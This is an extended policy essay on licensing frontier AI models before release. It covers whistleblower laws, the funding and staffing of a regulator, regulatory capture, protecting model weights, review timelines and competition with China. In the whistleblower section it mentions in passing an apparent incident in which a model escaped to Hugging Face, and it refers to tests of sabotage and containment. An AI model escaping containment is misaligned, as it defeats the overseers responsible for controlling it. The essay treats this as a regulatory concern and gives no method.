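Volkswagen's regulators could tell that something was wrong without an insider, because road tests had shown its diesel cars emitting far more than they did in the laboratory. For more than a year, the company answered questions about this with false or incomplete explanations. American regulators then declined to approve its 2016 diesel models until it explained the difference. In August 2015, as *Certified Safe* recounts, an employee defied supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the software that cut emissions during tests. The company confessed soon afterward.

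The employee's account settled the matter partly because regulators already had a suspicious measurement and could withhold something the company wanted. An AI regulator would have similar leverage but often no such measurement, because internal use has no equivalent of a road test. It would need insiders to raise the alarm as well as explain what happened. The case also supports letting examiners interview engineers without their managers present, since this employee was already dealing with the regulators for the company and had orders to mislead them.

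Employees of AI companies have had good reasons to stay quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a right to warn the public.

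Some employees now speak up anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that neither company was acting responsibly. Later that month, as Lau and colleagues note, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned executives that model tests were poorly supervised, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings to protect the release schedule. A regulator with the right powers could demand the test records, which reporters can't do.

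### What the law protects

American whistleblower laws mostly protect private-sector employees who report a violation of the law, and many of the gravest AI dangers don't yet violate any law. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an OpenAI employee had foreseen the escape to Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that employee from being fired.

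Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap. It would protect AI employees who tell a manager or the government about what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades. The bill would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the defense bill. The proposal had not come to a vote by August.

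California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It covers reports about danger only when the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, which an engineer may find hard to judge from one strange log. Late amendments also limited protection to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). A product engineer who noticed a colleague using an unapproved model might not qualify. But large developers must offer covered employees an anonymous internal channel, and a separate California law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct.

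The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. A company that punishes someone who made a report has to prove it had another reason. The directive covers breaches of the law rather than dangers in general, and it offers little protection to an engineer who works in San Francisco.

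| Law or bill | Who is protected | What they can report | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | AI employees, plus contractors in the defense-bill version | Violations of law and substantial, specific dangers | No |
| California SB 53 | Employees who assess or manage serious safety risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53 | No |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | No |

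Salvador wants whistleblowers to be rewarded as well as protected, and points to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which awarded them more than $500 million in 2021. In large cases, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. If an approval law paid the same share and fined companies $1 million for each day of unapproved internal use, a company that hid a model for 180 days would be fined $180 million, and the whistleblower would receive between $18 million and $54 million. An employee with valuable equity might need a sum of that size to come forward.

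The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward and protect people who report violations of export controls. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* shows that the Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but the House still has to pass it. It would help a regulator learn of smuggled chips, but not of a model in secret use at an American company.

### Why protection should come earlier

Salvador leaves whistleblower measures until the first approvals, but one of his own observations supports protecting whistleblowers earlier. He notes that once a law made unapproved training or use illegal, ordinary protections would cover people who reported it. Special protection for people who report lawful dangers is therefore most useful in the years before the approval law takes effect. Rewards can wait because they come out of fines, which a regulator can't impose until the rules exist.

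Whistleblower protection also costs little, and senators have already drafted the legislation. As an invented example, suppose 50 people know about a secret deployment, and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If protection raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 92 percent.

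People on a team tend to share the same loyalties and fears, so their chances of reporting aren't independent, and the real figures would probably be lower. A company could also tell fewer people. If only five knew, the same protection would raise the chance of a report from about 10 percent to 23 percent. As AI agents take over more of the work, a secret project may need very few people, so the law would be more effective if Congress passed it while such projects still employed many.

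One reasonable objection is that an employee could reveal trade secrets or make a dangerous technique public when making a complaint. The law can limit this risk by protecting reports to a manager, a regulator or Congress, but not the publication of technical details. Another is that some reports will be mistaken or malicious, and officials will have to spend time on them. The more serious problem is that a warning achieves little if the agency that receives it can't follow it up. CAISI, for example, tests models but can't order a company to hand over its records.

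That problem is a reason to add a few lines to the whistleblower bill, not to delay it. Congress could name one office to receive the reports, give it staff with security clearances and let it subpoena the relevant records. If the defense bill included both those lines and the Grassley amendment, employees could be protected up to a year before the bill's chip provisions had to take effect.

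## Who would staff and pay the regulator, and could it keep secrets?

Before the first application arrives, the regulator needs people to write the conditions and build the tests. Its examiners then have to repeat some of each company's experiments, try to break the model's safeguards and find the weak step in its safety case. Inspectors have to visit data centers, and investigators follow up incidents and whistleblower reports. Most of these jobs require people who could also work for an AI company.

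### How large an agency?

*Certified Safe* offers the FAA and the FDA as comparisons. The FAA's Aircraft Certification Service employs more than 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The FDA had a budget of $7.2 billion in 2024, including $4.6 billion for the safety of medical products. Company fees covered $2.4 billion of that $4.6 billion.

An AI regulator could be much smaller than the FDA. The FDA's medical staff oversee about 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Most experiments on a model are also much faster than a flight test or a clinical trial. Salvador adds that the regulator would learn from confidential results on earlier models, which no single company could see.

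A rough budget with invented numbers shows the scale. Suppose the regulator receives 12 full applications a year, and each occupies ten examiners for four months. It would then need 40 examiners, plus 25 people to write conditions and tests, 15 to inspect sites and investigate incidents, and 20 to handle security, law and management. At $350,000 each, including overhead, these 100 people would cost $35 million a year. Computing would add $12 million ($1 million per application), laboratory trials and contractors $10 million, and secure premises $15 million, for a total of $72 million a year.

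Applications won't arrive evenly, though. Companies often release rival models within days of each other, and if six applied in the same month, the regulator would need 60 examiners instead of 40. It would have to keep spare staff or make some companies wait.

### The agencies that exist now

The obvious American candidate is CAISI, which the Commerce Department recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has experience with unreleased models. In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It has also published evaluations of Chinese models and reported security flaws in DeepSeek's.

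CAISI also lost two directors that year. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

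CAISI has also largely stopped publishing its findings. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Budd, cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop. Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI continue publishing. CAISI's website does carry an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's report, but an approval regulator would have to explain its decisions on American models too.

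CAISI's legal mandate is a poor fit for approvals. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations, while the June executive order gave the classified hacking test to other agencies. CAISI must also protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and CAISI would have a similar conflict if it had a veto.

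Britain's AI Security Institute is much better resourced. DSIT, the British science ministry, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. The institute lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By late 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. But it depends on companies' cooperation and can't stop a release. Even if it could block a release in Britain, an American company could still sell the model at home.

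The European Commission's AI Office is the only one of the three with strong legal powers. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, though many worked on policy and innovation rather than safety. It relies partly on contractors for technical work and can call on a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models are only four months old, so it has had little chance to show that it can judge a model.

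| Body | Money | Staff | Power over a release | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Six small teams | None | Legal power, money, a permanent head |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | None | Legal power |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025 | The Commission can restrict or recall | Approval before release, experience of testing |

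None of the candidate agencies could take on approvals today. In the US, the quickest way to create one that could is probably to move CAISI's scientists into a new regulator and house them in the Energy Department's laboratories, which have large computers and decades of experience guarding nuclear secrets. The NSA also has the security and knows hacking well. But it collects intelligence by breaking into computers, so it may want to use a model's most dangerous abilities itself, and it rarely explains its decisions in public.

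### Money and people

The think tank IFP puts CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, of which Congress appropriated $10 million and a government technology fund lent the rest. It estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year to do a minimal version of the work it already has, and $84 million, roughly the price of one F-35 fighter, to do all of it. If the US spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million.

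The administration has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, but it prepared that request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared. A House committee approved a bill in June that would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At IFP's estimate of about $350,000 per technical employee, $20 million would pay for about 57 people and leave nothing for computing. Representative Obernolte, the sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Even if the bill passes, Congress still has to appropriate the money each year.

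Money alone won't fill the posts. Government employs about 15 percent of Americans but only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates, according to figures Salvador cites. In a 2020 CSET report, AI PhDs ranked government below universities and companies for professional growth, colleagues and freedom to pursue their research interests. Background checks also put off some candidates.

The usual federal pay scale tops out at about $195,000 in Washington. IFP notes that NIST can pay senior scientists more under special rules, and Congress has for years let financial regulators such as the SEC set higher pay. No agency could match a leading developer, where one departing employee had nearly $2 million in equity at stake, but it may not need to. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, close to the US limit, and still recruited researchers from leading developers.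 It could offer them interesting work, access to unreleased models and good colleagues, which AI PhDs found lacking in government.

CAISI could make a similar offer, but not while its leadership and independence are in doubt. In December 2025 it was looking for experts through federal hiring, guest researcher posts and work with nonprofits, ExecutiveGov reported. By the end of September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* stated that none of CAISI's six teams was hiring. In October, a Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argued that rebuilding government expertise has to start now.

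Secondments would bring in staff sooner. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some nonprofits can lend staff to a federal agency, usually for up to two years. The act doesn't cover employees of AI companies, which avoids a conflict of interest but excludes many of the people who know frontier models best. IFP regards such loans as stopgaps. Outside experts could also advise on individual applications, as Salvador suggests, but the regulator needs permanent staff who remember why it approved earlier models.

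### Fees without capture

Companies could easily pay for the regulator. In the invented budget, $72 million spread over 12 applications comes to $6 million each, about 4 percent of the $140 million cost of a 10²⁶-operation training run.

A regulator funded by application fees risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. If two developers filed eight of the 12 applications, they would supply two-thirds of the regulator's income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, one bank, Washington Mutual, paid 12 to 15 percent of the fees that supported its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office knew of serious problems with the bank's mortgages for years but did little to correct them. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office.

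To reduce this risk, Congress could set the fees by formula and charge every covered company each year, whether or not it applied for approval. The money would go to the Treasury, so the agency's budget would not depend on keeping any company happy. The FDA's model is less suitable in one respect, because the FDA negotiates review targets with industry every five years as part of the fee agreement.

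IFP also supports a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could fund fellowships and joint projects. That would be useful for a research center but awkward for a regulator, which could end up accepting gifts from companies whose models it was reviewing. Philanthropic money poses a similar problem if the donors also invest in AI companies.

### Examiners, residents and auditors

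Using the agency's own examiners is the simplest arrangement. They can compare applications from rival companies and can't lose a contract by refusing an application. But they know each company mainly from what it submits, so they would have trouble noticing if it used an unapproved model internally.

Resident examiners would have a better chance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and federal examiners work full time inside the largest banks. Five resident examiners at each of six AI companies would cost about $10.5 million a year. The examiners could attend meetings where engineers discuss a new model, read logs the same day, and ask why a cluster is busy when no project is supposed to be using it. Senator Kelly's plan for federal standards includes resident examiners.

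Placing examiners inside a company doesn't guarantee that they will act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had resident examiners at Wells Fargo while the bank's employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The agency's own review found that examiners learned in 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices but didn't follow them up properly. Residents may come to share the outlook of the people they see every day, or hope for a job with them. The nuclear commission limits inspectors to seven years at one site. An AI regulator should move its residents sooner and leave approval decisions to colleagues who work elsewhere.

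Private auditors can bring in experts who don't want a government job. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can audit. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors are an example. The main weakness is that companies usually choose and pay their auditors. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while a private firm that it paid certified its quality system for European regulators. The firm's auditors announced most of their visits in advance.

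An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator, covering 473 industrial plants. Under the usual rules, plants hired their own auditors, who reported many pollution readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had some readings repeated. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. An AI audit is harder to repeat than a chimney reading, but an AI regulator could appoint and pay auditors the same way.

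Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed going further and having private regulators compete for business. Governments would set the goals and require companies to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. Supporters hope competition would produce better tests. Salvador has three objections: a handful of developers is too few to support a market, private regulators have little reason to share what they learn and may go out of business, and a developer's model is too valuable to hand to a small firm. The sharing problem seems fixable, since a license could require private regulators to give all their findings to the government. The small market is harder to fix, because a regulator with three customers would find it very difficult to say no to one of them.

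California is testing a lighter combination with SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Ziosi and others call this "trust but verify" in a Carnegie report. They argue that California will have to strengthen its network of outside evaluators, make sure officials get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, so the state will often be checking a company's account of its tests rather than the model itself. These checks may reveal broken promises, but they can't replace the repeated experiments that an approval decision needs.

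### The 737 MAX and checks by the company

Salvador suggests the regulator could leave much of the work to applicants, for example by using automated tests from developers it trusts. Aviation shows why this is attractive and how it can fail. The FAA lets selected Boeing employees check compliance on its behalf while Boeing continues to pay them. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX.

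Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a feature for rare high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. Key FAA officials did not learn the full extent of the change, so they had no reason to take back the work they had delegated.

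The Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA weren't fully independent either. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the people Boeing appoints to these roles and barred the company from interfering with their work.

Salvador thinks AI companies would have less reason to cheat than Boeing, because they need new approvals much more often. But Boeing was also racing to match a new Airbus, and it wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra simulator training. AI developers have closer rivals and even less time.

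Some delegation is still sensible. Heron's developer could run routine tests for stereotypes or refusals, and the regulator could repeat a sample of them. The regulator should run the decisive tests of biological risk, sabotage and containment itself. A material change to the model should cancel any delegation that depended on the old description, so that officials look at the change before deciding who checks it.

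### What the regulator would have to protect

A regulator that repeats experiments needs access to the weights, sometimes for models more dangerous than the public versions. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* records that developers may already give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The regulator would also hold training schedules, private test questions, the names of whistleblowers and lists of successful attacks.

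Government security is not always good enough to keep secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA. Hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. A central store of several companies' models would be an even more tempting target.

The regulator could reduce the risk by holding fewer copies. Examiners could test a model in a sealed room at the company, on machines that both sides had inspected, though they would have to prevent the company from recording the private questions. When the regulator does need its own copy, it can limit how fast data leaves the machine. If Heron's weights fill 2 terabytes, copying them out at one megabit per second would take about 185 days. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of test answers every second, so the limit would hardly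 slow the examiners.

An insider could still carry model weights out of the building on a drive. Salvador proposes giving only a few employees access to the weights. The regulator could also require two people to approve every transfer and keep logs that neither can edit.

Disclosure requests are easier to handle. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, and a federal employee who leaks trade secrets can go to prison. Salvador points to the FAA's program for protecting sensitive records as a model. An AI statute could specifically exempt weights, private tests and working attacks. To keep the regulator from using secrecy to hide bad decisions, the statute could also require it to publish which conditions a model met or failed and why.

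What employees remember is harder to protect. An examiner who has spent months with one company's unreleased model would be valuable to that company's rivals. The field is small, and people move between jobs within it. According to the Carnegie report's notes on its contributors, one author has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Those moves are not improper, but an approval regulator would hold far more sensitive information.

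Salvador suggests a waiting period before regulatory staff can join a developer. Senior federal bank examiners already must wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. A longer wait would protect secrets better but make recruitment harder, especially among young researchers who expect to move between government and industry. The regulator could pay people while they wait. Paying five leavers a year at the top ordinary salary would cost about $1 million, which is little compared with the value of what they know.

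### Would companies share enough without this?

Companies already share some evidence with CAISI and METR, but they choose what to share and could stop. A legal duty to share would produce more documents, but a company that didn't trust the regulator could interpret each request narrowly, dispute it in court or avoid writing down its worst findings. The company would also have a good argument for refusing to hand over a model that lacks safeguards if the regulator couldn't keep it secure.

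Salvador wants information and personnel security in place by the time of the first approvals. That is slightly too late, because the regulator handles its first real model during the trial run. If secure premises and cleared staff take as long to arrange as trained examiners, work on them also has to start by month 6 of the 24-month example. The waiting period should be in place even earlier, in the first employment contracts, because staff who joined without one could reasonably refuse to accept it later.

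## How can approval be kept from taking too long or shutting out small companies?

An approval process delays a model because the company has to run tests it would otherwise skip, wait for officials to decide, and repeat tests when it changes the model. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador rates this overhead as a deep challenge because speeding up the process may make its decisions less reliable. He estimates that no lead in AI lasts longer than a year, so the acceptable delay may be quite short.

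Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the required experiments rather than the agency's decision. Faster examiners therefore help only up to a point. If one of Heron's conditions calls for a laboratory trial with novices, the trial takes months no matter how quickly examiners review the results.

Suppose Heron has finished training, and the company and the regulator then need 40 days to agree on the conditions and tests. The tests take 60 days and the regulator's checks another 50. Heron fails one condition, so the company fine-tunes it, spends 30 days repeating half the tests and waits 20 more for the regulator to check the results. If the examiners are also busy with another model for 40 days, Heron is released 240 days after training. With these invented durations, the regulator's checks account for only 70 of the 240 days.

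### What happened with drugs and nuclear power

Salvador expects reviews to get faster with practice, citing the FDA, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. The agency was approving many more drugs by 2022.

Practice was probably only part of the reason. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) examined all 1,355 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees to speed up its work to 9.9 months after a 2012 law widened the faster routes to approval. The FDA now aims to act on priority drugs within six months and on others within ten.

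The evidence behind the approvals also changed. After the 2012 law, 74 percent of new drugs had at least one special designation or used a faster route, compared with 49 percent before 1992. Some of these routes accept indirect evidence, such as a laboratory measurement likely to predict a benefit to patients. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues conclude that drugs reach the market faster, but that researchers still need to find out how much the drugs approved this way help patients. An AI regulator could copy the extra staff and time goals without accepting weaker evidence.

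These figures measure time from when a company submits its application, so they leave out the years of clinical trials before it. Even if a regulator halved its review time, most of the delay would remain.

Nuclear power is the usual example given of approval regulation stifling an industry. Salvador uses it too, but adds that it is unclear how much of the decline regulation caused, since US electricity generation also stagnated. Critics of the regulators have a good case about the period after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when new safety requirements forced utilities to redo work on half-built plants. But utilities had already been canceling reactors for several years because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

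A later project suggests that waiting for a license can be a fairly small part of the problem. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two reactors in 2008 and had their license by early 2012. They then took more than 11 years to finish the first reactor, and the project cost over twice the original estimate. The plants that had to be redone offer a more useful lesson for AI, which is that the regulator should settle its conditions before a company spends most of its money.

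### How many reviews would overlap?

Salvador assumed that a developer releases a new-generation model every one to two years, based on OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude 3. He also expected the regulator to have few projects open at once, because training a model above the compute threshold is so expensive.

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list 11 model launches between February 5 and October 7, 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, bringing the total to 12 in just over nine months, or one every 25 days on average. Fable and Mythos models that launched together count as one because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

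The table assumes each review ended on the day the model launched. The last column counts only the models that seem to have been more capable than anything Anthropic had released before: Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview (which went only to selected organizations in April and isn't in the notes), and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

| Length of review | Average number open, all launches | Most open at once, all launches | Most open at once, most capable models only |
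|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 | 3 | 1 |
| 90 days | 3.6 | 5 | 2 |
| 180 days | 7.1 | 9 | 3 |

This isn't a completely fair test of Salvador's figure, because he counted generations, and several of these launches may be fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. But under his rules, fine-tuning before release can require repeating a large share of the tests, so the regulator would have to deal with those versions too.

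If the regulator reviewed every launch and had staff for three 90-day reviews at a time, it could finish one every 30 days. Anthropic alone would submit one every 25 days, so the queue would keep growing even if no other company applied. The tiered system of short notices and full applications would do more to prevent this than hiring a few extra examiners.

Long reviews also make products obsolete. Fable 5 launched on June 9. If a 180-day review had begun that day, the model would have come out on December 6, almost four weeks after Anthropic actually launched Fable 5.2.

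### Doing the work earlier

Salvador's design saves time by having the company and the regulator agree on the conditions and tests while the model is training. In aircraft certification, this planning is a separate stage before any testing. Heron's training run takes 87 days, so the 40 days of planning could fit inside it, with some late changes if a new ability appears in the last checkpoints.

He would also have the company submit each result as soon as it is ready. Similarly, for some drugs that treat serious conditions, the FDA reviews parts of an application before the company has finished the rest. The regulator still needs time at the end to consider all the evidence as a whole, because safeguards that each passed review can still fail together.

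The regulator can make some decisions before a company submits a particular model. It could approve a data center for models up to a stated security level, so that a company wouldn't have to prove each time that the same locks and access rules are adequate. It could also publish accepted test methods. Similarly, the FAA issues "advisory circulars" that explain how a manufacturer can show compliance with a common rule, and a company that follows one has less to argue about with the agency.

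Suppose the planning happens during training, and the regulator does 35 of its 50 days of checking while the tests are still running. Heron then needs 60 days for tests and 15 for the final review. If most of the tests are automated, repeating half of them after the repair might take 10 days, and checking the results another 10. If there are also enough examiners to avoid a queue, the total falls from 240 days to 95 without dropping any tests.

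### Changing a model after approval

Companies often fine-tune a released model when someone finds a way around its safeguards. If every change needed approval, attackers could keep using a known weakness while the fix waited for review. A company might also leave a small flaw alone because fixing it would require new tests. The FDA tells medical device makers that most security patches don't need a new review, partly to correct a common belief that they do.

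Salvador would let the company notify the regulator and keep the model in service during the repair. If the change was significant, the company and the regulator would repeat a sample of the tests. This seems right for repairs that only tighten a safeguard, as long as the company can quickly go back to the old version if the new one behaves badly. Salvador also sees no need for companies to renew their certifications regularly.

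Other changes need a clearer rule. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from ControlAI, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligent AI, would require separate licenses for training a model, running a large computing site and building applications on a licensed model. An application would get automatic approval if it was substantially similar to one that already had a license and involved no significant increase in capability.

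That would spare the regulator many routine cases. But if the regulator checked only for an increase in capability, it could treat Mythos 5 as a minor variation on Fable 5, although Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable's safeguards. The regulator should also ask who can use the model, which tools it can reach and which safeguards the company has loosened.

| Change | What the company does first | Longest wait |
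|---|---|---|
| A repair that only tightens safeguards | Notifies the regulator | None |
| Fine-tuning for a new use, with the same users, tools and safeguards | Repeats a short set of tests | 10 days |
| Looser safeguards, new tools or a wider group of users | Repeats every test the change could affect | 30 days |
| A model more capable than any the regulator has approved | Files a full application | 90 days |

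The waiting times are only suggestions. Companies would have a reason to describe large changes as small ones, so the regulator should check a random sample of notices and be able to move a change into a stricter category. It should also compare each version with the one it originally approved, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

### When a deadline passes without a decision

A deadline has little effect unless the law states what happens when the regulator misses it. The 30-day window in the June executive order, for instance, doesn't require officials to decide anything.

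From 1938 to 1962, US law treated a drug application as approved if FDA did not respond within 60 days, according to FDA's *1962 Drug Amendments*. FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* reports that companies filed more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years. That is roughly 670 a year, so about 110 applications were within their 60-day period at any time.

The 60-day rule protected companies from a slow agency, but it also meant that a drug could be approved because an overworked reviewer didn't get to it in time. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the manufacturer's application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. A less stubborn reviewer might have let the deadline pass. According to the FDA, Margaret Hamburg, a later commissioner, called the rule one of the law's serious shortcomings.

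If silence counts as refusal, an official who dislikes a company can block its model by doing nothing, and an agency without enough money would block models by accident.

The choice depends on how bad each mistake is. In the earlier example of retests, a wrongful refusal cost $500 million and a wrongful approval $50 billion. With those invented figures, automatic approval makes sense only if the undecided model has less than about a 1 percent chance of breaching a condition. Models still undecided at the deadline are likely to be the difficult ones, so the chance could easily be higher.

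If the agency doesn't respond in time, a full application should count as refused and a minor change as approved. The company also needs a quick way to challenge inaction in court, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. For a full application, the court should order the agency to decide within a couple of weeks rather than judge the model itself.

Even a sensible deadline can lead to rushed decisions. Daniel Carpenter and two other researchers found in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. The regulator needs a way to pause the deadline when evidence is missing, but it should have to name the missing evidence in writing. Otherwise it could keep asking for more and delay a decision indefinitely without missing a deadline.

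### Would approval give China the lead?

Competition with China is a serious objection to an approval regime because the US can regulate its own companies much more easily than Chinese ones. If American companies waited for approval while Chinese ones released equally capable models, customers would switch, and the American companies would have less money for research. The US could also lose a military advantage. If Chinese developers took the lead, the world could end up relying on models that had weaker safeguards and that no US regulator had examined.

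How much of its lead the US would lose depends on what companies are allowed to do while they wait for approval. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead, and approval adds three months to every public release. Their public models would then be five months ahead. The lead wouldn't shrink again with the next model, as long as the companies kept training and doing research during the review. But if they were only three months ahead, the delay would erase the lead.

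Requiring approval before internal use could do more damage, because companies increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. A company that produces a new generation every six months would complete six in three years, but only four if it had to wait three months before using each one in its own research. Avoiding this delay is the best argument for agreeing on containment and monitoring before training.

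Salvador replies that approval also protects the American lead, because its security requirements make models harder to steal. Delaying public release helps too, since rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers. The regulator could also let the armed forces use a model under strict controls while its application for public release was still pending.

These replies support a fast process with strong security, but they don't justify a slow one. A three-month delay may be worth some lost sales if the model could help make a biological weapon, but not if the delay happens because nobody had time to check the application.

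### Small companies and newcomers

Salvador thinks burdens on small companies are a minor problem, because hardly any of them train frontier models and newcomers at the frontier tend to have a lot of money. His example is Elon Musk's xAI, which investors valued at $24 billion in 2024.

The argument that an application costs little compared with training was more convincing with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a full application costs $10 million. That would add about 7 percent to the cost of a $140 million run of 10²⁶ operations, but about 70 percent to a $14 million run of 10²⁵. A rule that also considers a company's research spending would exempt most startups from the full process, but not a well-funded one with a single large model.

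Delay may hurt a newcomer more than the cost of testing does. A startup that spends $10 million a month and has no other product would lose $60 million during a six-month review. An established company can keep selling its older models and launch others while it waits. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Sonnet 5 on June 30, when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still unavailable because of the export-control directive.

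Established companies would also have an advantage with the regulator. A good reputation can raise a company's chance of approval and shorten the expected wait, according to Carpenter and Ezell. This can happen without corruption, because examiners know the company's methods and have checked its earlier work, while even a careful newcomer has no such record.

Salvador would offset these disadvantages with subsidies and extra help from the regulator. Paying the full $10 million for each of three newcomers a year would cost $30 million. The regulator could also let newcomers use its testing machines. Published test methods would probably help them most, since the large companies will already have learned what the regulator accepts. None of this requires lower safety standards for small companies, whose models can be just as dangerous.

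Drug law offers a precedent for subsidizing some applicants. Since 1983, companies developing drugs for rare diseases have been eligible for tax credits, research grants and written advice on designing their studies, and they don't have to pay the review fees introduced in 1992. But help for special cases can become common. Drugs with at least one rare-disease designation rose from 21 percent of new approvals before the 1992 fee law to 53 percent after the 2012 fee law. A subsidy for small AI companies should therefore depend on the combined spending of a company and its owners, or large developers could set up small subsidiaries to claim it.

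### Models that never pass through the gate

A developer abroad can publish a model's weights, and Americans can download them without anyone's permission. If approved models come out much later or refuse far more requests, some users will switch to unapproved ones. The regime would then slow the companies that cooperate with it without changing what the least careful users do.

The regulator could require approval before a company in the US hosts such a model for customers. That would cover many businesses, but not someone who runs a downloaded copy at home. The regulator also couldn't recall downloaded copies.

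An approval regime would still be useful if the most capable models were closed. If open models reached the same abilities eight months later, refusing to approve a dangerous closed model would keep its abilities from the public for up to eight months. In that time, software companies could repair flaws or health agencies could prepare for an outbreak. A refusal would achieve much less if the gap fell to one month.

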